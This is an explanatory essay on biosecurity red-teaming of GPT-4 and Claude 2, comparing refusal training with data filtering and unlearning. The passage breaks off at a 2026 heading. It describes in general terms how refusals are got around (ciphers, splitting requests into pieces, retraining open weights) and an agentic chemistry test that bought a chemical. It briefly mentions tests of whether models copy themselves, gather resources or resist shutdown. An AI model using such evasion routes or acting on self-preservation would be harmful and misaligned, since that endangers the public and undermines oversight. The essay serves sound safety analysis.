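# Biosecurity red-teaming in the GPT-4 and Claude 2 reports, and the case for removing dangerous knowledge from models

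## What is biosecurity red-teaming, and where can a developer intervene?

In biosecurity red-teaming, specialists test an AI model by trying to draw dangerous biological information out of it, so that its developer learns how it could help someone with bad intentions. Biosecurity is the wider field of policies and practical measures that protect people, animals and plants from harmful pathogens and toxins, whether these arise in nature or someone releases them on purpose.

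In August 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished training its language model GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it, including specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear risks. It published their findings about seven months later in the *GPT-4 System Card*, which appeared with the model's public launch in March 2023. Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, started a project with biosecurity experts in early 2023 and described it that July in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023).

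### How a model comes to hold information

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these numbers in two main stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model predicts the next word in text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. The next word of a chemistry textbook is easier to predict if the weights encode some chemistry, so the model builds up knowledge as a by-product, without anyone writing facts into it. That knowledge is spread across the weights, so there is no single place where an engineer could find and delete it.

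Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but answers questions badly. OpenAI's expert testers had trouble using the base version of GPT-4 effectively, and the company focused its published analysis on two later versions instead.

Those later versions came from fine-tuning, the second stage. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Then the model produces several answers to one request, and people rank them. A separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which makes the kinds of answers raters prefer more common. OpenAI told its raters to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. This is called refusal training, and it rewards a model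 for declining requests even if it could answer them.

Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, and fine-tuning mostly shapes how the model uses it. This division is accurate enough for what follows, although further training can also add knowledge. For example, training a model on many medical images will teach it some medicine.

### Declining to answer and not knowing

Suppose a bakery keeps its ginger biscuit recipe secret, but a former employee once posted it on an obscure forum. One developer pretrains a model on text that includes the forum page, then trains the model to decline requests for the recipe. Another developer removes the page from the training data before pretraining, so the model never sees it. Neither model gives the recipe to a user who asks for it.

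A model trained to refuse requests for a recipe still has the recipe in its weights. Its training covers the requests that somebody thought of and those that resemble them closely enough. A user might get around it by asking in Morse code, or by asking about the spices on Monday and the oven temperature on Tuesday. Bengio and colleagues list ciphers and splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces among the known ways around safeguards, though they add that many current models now resist most of these methods. No rephrasing can extract the recipe from a model that doesn't have it stored.

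The second model's ignorance is not a complete safeguard, though. The model may invent a plausible recipe, and a user who cannot bake will not notice. It may also work out something close to the original from ordinary knowledge of baking. And if the user finds the forum page and pastes it into the conversation, the model can read and explain it like any other text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, observed this last effect in models they had trained without certain biology documents. The models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

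There is fairly direct evidence that GPT-4 still had the knowledge it refused to share. For a later study, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI gave expert participants a research-only version of the model that answered biologically risky questions without refusing. That version would have been of little use if the ordinary GPT-4 had not known the answers. O'Brien and colleagues quote a more general finding by Jain and colleagues from 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little further training can undo. There may be exceptions, but it still seems right to assume by default that training a model to refuse leaves its underlying abilities intact.

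### Four places to intervene

A developer who wants to keep dangerous biological knowledge from the public can change the training data, the trained weights, the model's behaviour or the system around the model.

A developer can act on the data through data filtering, which removes selected documents before the model learns from them. For GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers and word lists to find inappropriate erotic text, removed the flagged documents from the pretraining set, and removed personal information where feasible. It described no such filter for weapons-related text. Filtering has to happen early because a developer who later changes the list of removed documents must repeat pretraining, the expensive part, to get the full benefit. The developer must also decide whether to remove each document, and Bengio and colleagues point out that whether a text is harmful often depends on context.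 The forum page is easy to judge, but a general article on how ginger behaves in dough is harder.

If the model has already learned dangerous knowledge, the developer can try unlearning, which means training the model further to change its weights so that it no longer has, or can no longer use, that knowledge. Unlearning algorithms try to preserve the model's other abilities, but Bengio and colleagues note that current methods are not always robust and can damage those abilities. Filtering and unlearning together make up knowledge removal, since both aim to produce a model without the information.

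Refusal training is the main way to intervene on a model's behaviour. Like unlearning, it alters the weights, but the two differ in their aim and in what knowledge remains afterwards. Refusal training is meant to change how the model responds to certain kinds of request, and it can leave the knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, though a poor attempt may only hide it in another way.

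The last place a developer can intervene is outside the model. An output classifier is a separate system that checks the model's answers, sometimes together with the requests behind them, and blocks the harmful ones. An input classifier checks the request alone and can reject it before the model replies. The developer can also monitor use over time, suspend or ban accounts, and check who its customers are. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) group monitors with refusal training as measures that shield a dangerous capability from bad actors. These measures restrict access to the capability but leave it in the model.

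All of these outer measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model elsewhere and retrain it. The download doesn't include the classifiers or account bans, and the new owner can train the refusals away. The downloaded model still lacks any knowledge it lacked at release, although its new owner can try to add that knowledge through further training.

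### Some terms the testers used

Red-teaming came to AI from security work, where a team adopts an attacker's outlook and methods to find flaws in a plan or system before a real attacker does. With language models, the attack is usually text, and testers look for requests that produce answers the developer does not want. OpenAI used the narrower phrase "expert red teaming" for work by people with knowledge or experience of a particular field. Red-teaming can prove that a model is able to give a harmful answer, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another tester with more time or a better idea might succeed. OpenAI cautioned that its exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

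Developers publish some or all of such results in a system card or model card, a report on a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI preferred "system" because its document also covered measures outside the model, such as usage policies and monitoring. Developers write these reports about their own products, but the reports can still be frank. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023; WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction) described the GPT-4 card as "unusually explicit".

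Much of what the biology testers asked about was dual-use knowledge, information that serves both legitimate research and weapons work. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. A public-health official and an attacker both have good reason to ask it, and they may use the same words. This is a problem for all four interventions, because a filter or refusal that stops the attacker can also stop the official.

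Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and compare it with a group that has only the existing resources, commonly the internet. Take success at reproducing the ginger biscuits as the task:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 20 of 100 home bakers succeed with a search engine alone, and 26 of another 100 succeed with the search engine and the model, the uplift is six percentage points. Uplift can also be measured by comparing hours spent or errors made. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. If the recipe is the first result in any search, a model that reproduces it perfectly adds almost nothing. The model may also add little if the hard part is knowing by touch when the dough is ready. This is tacit knowledge,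 a practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in text. A red-teamer who extracts an accurate recipe has therefore shown what the model can produce, but not yet that it helps anyone bake better.

### From crowdworkers to specialists

In late summer 2022, around the time OpenAI was recruiting its experts, Anthropic published a large red-teaming study that used almost no subject expertise. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's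 success from 0 to 4. The researchers left the definition of "harmful" to the workers because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

This produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without various safeguards. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger according to an automated harmlessness score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend. The hardest models to attack generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that scored as least harmful, though the researchers thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive. When reviewers labelled a sample of the attacks by subject, the most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent misconduct (such as lying and cheating) and bullying, while "terrorism and organised crime" was among the less common.

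The method makes sense for insults and hate speech because the harm is in the words, and an ordinary adult who reads them can recognise it. Even so, people disagreed more than one might expect. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of conversations and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would give. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale with the original attacker's rating included. The highest value was 0.55, when the researchers counted only the reviewers and reduced the ratings to yes or no.

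The danger of an answer about weapons depends on whether it is correct, complete and specific enough to act on, and a layman can hardly tell a working procedure from fluent nonsense. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers had asked about explosives and illegal drugs, and the researchers admitted that they did not know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the replies. They had also tried asking workers how actionable the replies were, and got no clear signal. In one exchange they reproduce, the assistant went along with a harmful request for a while using made-up information, and the conversation still scored as relatively harmful. The automated score could not fix this problem, because the researchers had trained the scoring model on the crowdworkers' own choices.

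The crowd's knowledge also limited which attacks it tried. The models had learned from computer code as well as prose, but the researchers found no attempts in the data to get the models to write harmful software. They suspected that more domain experts might have tried this. One remedy they proposed was red-teaming by outside organisations with specialist knowledge.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 and Anthropic's biosecurity project both took that approach, using testers who could tell a correct answer from one that was only alarming. The reports that followed in 2023 described the risk as a model giving someone information they would otherwise struggle to find, but their safeguards acted mostly on the model's behaviour.

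## What did the experts who tested GPT-4 do and report?

The experts who tested GPT-4 checked for much more than whether it could help with weapons. OpenAI recruited over 50 outside experts, mainly from 13 fields that included law, education and economics as well as chemistry, nuclear risks and biological risks. An even split would have put about four in each field, but OpenAI published no breakdown, so outsiders don't know how many were recruited for biology.

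### Who the testers were

OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022. By September, Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, was already using early versions of the model, according to the university's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023). OpenAI chose people for their research or experience in an area of risk, and acknowledged that this introduced bias. The testers tended to have higher degrees or industry careers, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company also thought its recruitment method probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Testers recruited to look for biological risks will look for them, so the weapons section in the system card does not in itself show that weapons stood out among all the things people might do with GPT-4.

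More than a dozen testers later spoke to the Financial Times for *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), which reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Fifty people would therefore have spent between 500 and 2,000 hours on all subjects together, and the higher figure is roughly one person's working year. Biology and chemistry may have had more than an equal share. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later listed the natural sciences among the areas OpenAI had prioritised for GPT-4, alongside cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power.

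OpenAI ran the tests in rounds. It first guessed which areas were riskiest and asked the experts to test them, then changed the model and asked for more tests. Paul Röttger, an Oxford researcher who studied online hate speech, told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that he reported harmful outputs, the company dealt with them, and he tried again later. OpenAI also used some of the testers' prompts to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

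These rounds produced mostly qualitative descriptions. OpenAI also built automated tests to estimate how likely the model was to produce hate speech, self-harm advice or advice on illegal acts. It published overall percentages for disallowed requests, but no comparable figure for weapons.

### The early model and the launch model

OpenAI focused on two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early was fine-tuned to follow instructions but had minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public, had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. In one example from the card, a user asks how to launder money without detection. GPT-4-early complies, while GPT-4-launch apologises and declines. OpenAI warned that it had picked such examples by hand.

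When OpenAI wrote about the risks of GPT-4, it often meant the behaviour of GPT-4-early, a version the public never got. A refusal from GPT-4-launch would not have shown whether the model could have given a good answer. GPT-4-early lacked most of those refusals, so testers could read its answers and judge them, and the developer could find out how much would be at stake if the safeguards failed. Ahmad and colleagues similarly say that testing models before adding safeguards tells developers about a model's "base level risks" while they can still decide what to do about them.

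Ahmad and colleagues point out that results from testing early versions do not describe the safety of the finished product and can go out of date, and that early versions do not always give the most helpful answers. GPT-4-early also refused some innocent requests. The final model could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI mentioned these improvements in connection with a separate test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, but they would presumably help with other tasks too. Tests of GPT-4-early therefore give a reasonable estimate of the underlying risk, though perhaps a slightly low one, and do not set an upper limit.

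It is uncertain which version of GPT-4 the testers used for the weapons findings, because OpenAI did not attach version names to the individual results in that part of the card. Its general remark about GPT-4-early suggests that most of them came from that version. So does the account of Lauren Kahn, a tester who studies how AI affects conflict between states, who told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she had worked largely with the "non-safety" model. But the one exchange printed in the weapons section comes from GPT-4-launch. The model is asked where to find certain published genetic data, and it names a public database. OpenAI noted that this information was already online and not specific enough for anyone to recreate a dangerous substance. Even after its safety training, the model answered some questions on sensitive biological subjects, which is probably what most biologists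 would want.

### The findings on weapons

OpenAI put these findings in a short section on proliferation, meaning attempts by states or anyone else to develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The experts tested whether GPT-4 could supply the information a person would need to develop, acquire or disperse any of these four kinds of weapon. OpenAI described information as one "ingredient" among several needed for proliferation and judged that access to GPT-4 was not sufficient by itself.

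The testers came closest to an experiment when they compared GPT-4 with traditional search engines on a set of questions they had chosen. Research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours "without sacrificing information accuracy". OpenAI concluded that a "key risk driver" was the model's ability to generate "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information". The model also put the results together in a way that a non-expert could understand.

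OpenAI saw a danger in GPT-4 saving people the work of finding and understanding public information. The ginger biscuit recipe from the previous section was public, but it was on an obscure forum. To find it, a searcher would have to learn that the forum existed, read through dozens of threads and tell the real recipe from other people's guesses. A model that had learned the page could give the recipe in one reply and explain any baking terms the user didn't know. The company expected this to matter most to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training, since a government weapons programme can hire people to do the research.

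OpenAI also described some of GPT-4's abilities in general terms. The model could describe common routes to such weapons, including past attempts that had succeeded, and the security measures that usually protect sensitive materials. It "re-engineered" some biochemical compounds already described online, including some that could harm individuals or whole populations. It could also identify mutations that affect a pathogen's ability to cause disease. These last two findings bear most directly on biology, and each takes up one sentence in the card.

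The testers also noticed that GPT-4 would criticise and give feedback on a user's plan for acquiring what was needed. It produced useful information about equipment, premises and companies, including companies more likely to break US export rules. A search engine can find a company, but it doesn't comment on the user's plan. Such feedback is closer to judgement than to information, so it fits rather badly with the idea that hard-to-find facts were the main danger.

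GPT-4 also failed often. Its answers were often too vague to use, or the solutions were impractical. Some contained factual errors that OpenAI thought could delay or sabotage an attacker's work. For example, the model repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and requests for multi-step instructions were more likely to get a vague or inaccurate reply. The testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 to develop such weapons.

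It is not obvious how the research could be faster with no loss of accuracy if the answers were so prone to error. The likeliest explanation is that the two statements are about different kinds of question. Someone who is gathering facts asks many short questions and can check the answers one at a time. Someone who is following a procedure needs every step to be right. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, a ten-step procedure would be entirely correct only about 60 per cent of the time:

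0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

These percentages are invented, since OpenAI published no error rates. But they illustrate how a model can be quite good at looking things up and still be a poor guide to a long piece of work.

OpenAI found that the inaccurate answers often looked persuasive, so a beginner might lose months to a wrong step. In 2023 this gave the public some accidental protection, which would shrink as models became more reliable over long answers.

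### The chemistry test with added tools

By itself, GPT-4 could only produce text. In a separate test, one of the red-teamers connected it to other software, including a search tool for scientific papers, a database of molecules and a catalogue of chemicals for sale. At each step, the model wrote out what to do next and named a tool. A program ran the tool and added the result to the conversation, and the model used that result to choose its next step.

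OpenAI's published example starts with a harmless compound, a leukaemia drug. The task was to propose an unpatented compound with similar properties and find a supplier for it. GPT-4-early searched the scientific literature for related drugs, then tried to use a tool to modify one of them. The tool returned an error because the model had entered the drug's name instead of its chemical notation, so the model looked up the notation in the molecule database. By chaining the tools, the tester found alternative compounds that were for sale. OpenAI warned that someone could repeat the process starting from a dangerous compound.

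The tester also tried to buy one of the suggested chemicals. The supplier's checks delayed the purchase, but the chemical arrived. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had known that the buyer was a university researcher or whether there had been a mistake. It concluded that buyers face some obstacles and that someone would have to investigate other suppliers and countries.

Unlike in the search comparison, much of the specific information here came from the tools, and GPT-4 chose what to look up and how to use the results. A model with gaps in its chemistry knowledge might still have managed a good part of the task.

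The card doesn't identify the tester, but White told Murgia about a very similar set-up. He had given GPT-4 access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He said the model suggested a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and then found a place to make it. White expected the technology to help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but he saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

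White's account seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that testers could not get new biochemical substances from the model. OpenAI may have meant GPT-4 without tools, since it discussed tools elsewhere in the card. It may also have meant more than a suggested compound. A chemist can't be sure that a proposed compound does what the model claims until somebody makes and tests it, and Murgia's article mentions no such test. White's experience is decent evidence that an expert with the right software could get worrying suggestions from GPT-4, but it is hardly evidence of a working weapon.

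### What testers and outside experts said in public

Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, gave the most detailed public account of testing from a security perspective. She told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she had spent about ten hours trying to establish whether GPT-4 was much more dangerous than, say, Google. She thought the procedural detail of its answers was "a little bit novel", but saw GPT-4 as one more tool for people who were already malicious. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said. Her remarks in Murgia's article two weeks later had a different emphasis: she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" when she looked at cyberattacks on military systems. The two comments are compatible, but either one alone would give the wrong idea of what she thought. Kahn and other security testers also found that the model's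 answers became considerably safer over the months of testing.

Kahn tested GPT-4 on disinformation, hacking and the deliberate corruption of data in military systems, so her reassurance doesn't carry over directly to biology. According to the Bulletin's report of her testing, there had been no rigorous testing of the speed of GPT-4 queries against other methods. This may refer only to Kahn's own sessions, or it may mean that the card's comparison with search engines was fairly informal. In either case, the saving of several hours looks more like an observation than a measurement.

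The Bulletin also asked people outside the project to read the findings. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted such a weapon, though he found the saving in research time more worrying. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a US security institute, said GPT-4 didn't seem to provide the scientific steps that come after acquiring the materials. But the Bulletin called even the general abilities described in the card "disquieting".

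Several people were more concerned about what would happen once GPT-4 had access to other systems. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, another US research centre, told the Bulletin that an internet connection might lead to live shopping lists for weapons. The testers Murgia interviewed were worried about plug-ins, which OpenAI had just introduced to connect ChatGPT to outside services. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who later worked on removing dangerous knowledge from models, wanted "much more robust safety evaluations" before AI could "wield the power of the internet". Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could assist with crimes, argued that testing had to continue after release because systems behave differently in real use.

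None of these accounts identifies a biology tester. Murgia's article lists 14 of the testers she interviewed and describes none of them as a biosecurity expert. The Bulletin mentions people with expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, but the testers it contacted disclosed no details of specific tests. OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name in the card without giving their fields. Almost everything publicly known about the biological testing therefore comes from a few sentences that OpenAI wrote about its own product.

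### How much weight the findings can bear

OpenAI had a sensible reason to withhold some of the material. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with the red-teaming on weapons proliferation, wrote on Twitter that "the goal was to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. That explains why OpenAI left out the dangerous questions and answers. It is less clear why it also left out the number of biology testers, the number of questions and the share of wrong answers, which would be of little use to an attacker.

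OpenAI was not obliged to publish details of the testing. Sherwood News, which later interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's models, found that no US federal law governed this kind of testing and that each company had its own approach. Ahmad and colleagues also treat disclosure as a choice, suggesting that a developer might describe the versions it tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced its decisions. OpenAI's card includes some information on each of these, but gives little detail about weapons. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, complained more generally that it remained unclear what AI red-teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. The GPT-4 exercise illustrates this, because the term covered everything from prompts for hateful jokes to the purchase of a chemical.

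The search-engine comparison is the hardest finding to interpret without numbers. If the testers tried 20 questions, GPT-4 might have saved three hours on two of them and ten minutes on each of the others, an average of 27 minutes. Or it might have saved three hours on every question. OpenAI's wording, that research was several hours shorter "in some cases", fits the first possibility better but doesn't rule out something close to the second. OpenAI also didn't say which of the four weapons areas the long savings came from, so they could all have come from nuclear questions.

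The order of the searches also matters, because a person who used a search engine first would already know part of the answer when timed with GPT-4. OpenAI did not describe varying the order or using separate groups, as a study of uplift would.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would be most useful to people without scientific training, but the only participants it described were expert red-teamers, who knew what to ask and could recognise and discard a bad answer. Their view that beginners would benefit is an informed judgement about other people, and it could overestimate or underestimate the benefit. A beginner has more to gain from a clear explanation than a specialist does, but is also much easier to mislead.

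Even so, it is reasonable to accept that some version of GPT-4 gave specialists accurate, hard-to-find information about weapons, and was sometimes faster than a search engine. A few good examples would be enough to establish this. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to invent a danger in a product it was about to sell. AI companies do benefit when their products look powerful, but a company that wanted to exaggerate would probably not have devoted so many lines to the model's vague answers and misconceptions about radioactivity.

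Readers can't tell from the card how often GPT-4 gave such information, how well it did in biology specifically, or whether it would have brought a beginner any closer to a weapon. The testers' failure to get new biochemical substances is also weak evidence of safety, since they had only 10 to 40 hours each. OpenAI returned to the question of beginners in an evaluation published in January 2024, which included biology students as well as experts. The evaluation found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive.

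## What did Anthropic's biosecurity testing find around the release of Claude 2?

Biosecurity experts who worked with Anthropic found that its models could sometimes answer questions about biological weapons as well as a specialist, though not often in most areas. After the company released Claude 2 in July 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these findings to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. The company published its post about the project the next day.

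Anthropic did not name the tested model in either place. The project had been running for about six months, so the experts may have worked with an earlier Claude, an unfinished Claude 2 or several versions. Their findings are evidence about Anthropic's models in the first half of 2023, but only probably about Claude 2.

### The model card and the tests at launch

Anthropic described Claude 2 in *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* (2023). In a later policy statement, *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic called this card a good illustration of its views on model cards and promised to release one with every future model.

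The tests that drew attention at the launch were of Claude 2's general behaviour. TIME reported that Anthropic had checked whether the model repeated common stereotypes and whether it was more likely than its predecessor to lie or produce harmful content, with mixed results. The article mentioned no tests on biology. Anthropic announced that Claude 2 did twice as well as the previous version, Claude 1.3, on a general set of harmful prompts.

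A score like that describes only the model's replies. Anthropic had trained Claude 2 partly with constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles and learns from the improved versions. In TIME's example, a model that at first explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi network learns to refuse. Like other refusal training, this can leave the knowledge in place, and the biosecurity experts wanted to find out how much knowledge the model contained.

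Anthropic later updated the card for a revised model with the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, which covers long documents and honesty but not biology. One of its results still has some bearing on weapons. Anthropic asked the model 150 factual questions, many of them very hard, and scored "I'm not sure" differently from a wrong answer. Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2 to decline to answer instead of stating something false. A model that answers "I'm not sure" instead of making an error offers less of the accidental protection that GPT-4's errors gave, because the user can tell which answers to distrust.

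Anthropic wrote in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had also contracted a third party to test its model for misuse relevant to national security, but it did not name the contractor or report any results. It did name the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had evaluated Anthropic's systems for a different danger, the ability to gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down.

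The contractor may have been Gryphon Scientific, a US biosecurity consultancy. Its executive chair told a Senate forum that the firm had worked with developers of leading language models since February 2023, including on red-teaming and controlled experiments (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). The dates fit Anthropic's project, but Anthropic's post didn't name a partner.

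### How the experts worked

Anthropic and the experts began by defining threat models, descriptions of how someone could cause harm and what they would need to do it. They asked what kind of information is dangerous, how a person would combine it, and how accurately and how often the model would have to answer to be dangerous. The crowdworkers in 2022 had rated each conversation by how harmful it seemed. The biosecurity experts needed a stricter standard, because a person who wants to cause harm often has to combine many accurate pieces of information, and a single alarming answer may be useless to them.

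It is less obvious why frequency matters. Suppose a model gives an expert-level answer to some question in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who asks 20 times will probably get at least one good answer:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An expert could pick the good answer out of the 20, but a beginner would have no way to choose between answers that contradict one another. The numbers are invented, but they show that a model that is only occasionally right can be useful to a specialist long before it is useful to a novice.

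Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with the experts over the six months. That is a modest amount of time, about six hours a week, although all of it went on biology. Anthropic didn't publish the number of experts. If OpenAI had about four biology testers who each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4, their total was 40 to 160 hours, so the two companies may have put similar effort into the subject. Anthropic thought any such project needed at least 100 hours of joint work by subject specialists and language model specialists.

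The experts used a secure interface Anthropic had built for them, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on its public versions, so they could ask repeated dangerous questions without losing their accounts. The model seems to have kept its refusal training, since the experts had to learn how to "jailbreak" it, or word requests to get around its refusals. The refusals make their results harder to interpret than those from GPT-4-early, and Anthropic did not report how often they kept the experts from getting an answer.

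Anthropic also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests, because specialists with decades of experience are scarce and a developer that trains new models every few months can't repeat 150 hours of interviews for each one. But the test questions and answers would be sensitive, so anyone who ran the tests would need strong information security. Anthropic built some quantitative tests during the project but did not publish the scores.

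### What they found

Anthropic found that the models of the time could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level". This was infrequent in most of the areas the experts studied but frequent in others. Anthropic understandably did not identify the areas, but it also did not say how many there were or what it counted as frequent.

How worrying this pattern is depends on who is using the model. Suppose a project needs knowledge from ten areas and the model is reliable in two. A novice would still lack the other eight, but a trained biologist who was missing only the two that the model does well would gain a lot. "Most areas" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds when the user already has some training. Anthropic did not publish enough to show which kind of person its models would have helped.

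Anthropic also found indications that larger models were more capable in this field, and it expected access to tools to add to their abilities, as White's chemistry experiment with GPT-4 had already suggested. It concluded from all of this that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with using the internet alone, and could enable them to do things they could not do at all without a language model. Anthropic judged that both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

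OpenAI's testers had mostly noticed the first kind of help, when GPT-4 saved them several hours of searching. A determined attacker can make up for lost hours by working longer, but someone who can't do a task at all may never manage it. A model that makes the task possible therefore changes who can attempt it.

Anthropic reported no measurement of either effect. It wanted to run a set of experiments repeatedly, including a comparison of the speed of models and search engines, but gave no result from such a comparison. Anthropic based its conclusion on the experts' reading of the model's answers and its own inference about what a bad actor could do with them. This is weaker evidence than a measurement of uplift, which later researchers attempted in several trials.

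Anthropic added that training changes and classifier-based filters had reduced the risk in its public model, but warned that neither would help if someone adapted a sufficiently capable open-weight model.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, and systems that might escape human control were a distant risk. He wanted the senators to focus on the risks two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science for people to misuse it on a large scale, especially in biology.

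Amodei explained that some steps in using biology to cause harm require a high level of expertise and knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic and its partners had studied whether AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps. He wrote that the systems could, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that systems in two to three years would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put suitable safeguards in place.

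OpenAI had described a slightly different danger four months earlier. It was worried about public information that is hard to find, while Amodei was talking about knowledge that a search engine or a textbook would not supply at all. He did not explain where a model trained largely on internet text would get such knowledge. It may come from research papers that an ordinary search does not bring up, or the model may work it out by combining facts from different sources. In the second case, a developer would have more trouble removing the knowledge, because there would be no document stating it to delete.

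His spoken warning was less careful than his written one. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he repeated the forecast that AI would fill in all the missing pieces but left out the condition about safeguards. In writing, he had said that this "could greatly widen" the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale attack. In the hearing, he spoke of "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", and carrying out an attack takes much more than technical capability.

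The senators and the press simplified it further. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written statements beforehand, told the hearing that some witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) summarised Amodei as saying that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons. Both summaries had a basis in the testimony, but they left out the qualifier "incompletely and unreliably".

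Amodei called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation". His testimony does contain the ingredients of one, for AI in general. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He multiplied the three together to get a rough measure of a system's power. At the low end, that gives growth of

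2 × 1.41 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

and at the high end

5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year.

The total would grow about 32-fold over two years at the slower rate, or 8,000-fold over three years at the faster rate. These figures only describe what goes into a model. Predicting what a model could do in biology also requires knowing how many of the missing steps it fills in at each level of power. Anthropic may have had such data from models of different sizes, but it published none, so outsiders could not check whether the extrapolation was straightforward.

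Amodei offered the senators private briefings instead. He said Anthropic had briefed a number of officials in government and at private research institutes, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". Their reaction suggests that the public summary had something substantial behind it. But they were reacting to Anthropic's account of its own work, and nobody outside the project reported repeating that work.

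Anthropic also had something to gain from these findings. Amodei used them to argue for mandatory safety tests before release, with misuse of biology among the first things to test, and for tight control of the supply of advanced chips. A company that already did such testing would find these rules easier to follow than some of its competitors would. But Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and he told legislators that his own product showed early signs of helping people make weapons, which most companies would not want to advertise. Anthropic probably believed what it said, whatever the strength of the evidence.

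### How the forecast looks in 2026

The three years ran out in July 2026. Whether the forecast came true depends on which version of it one uses.

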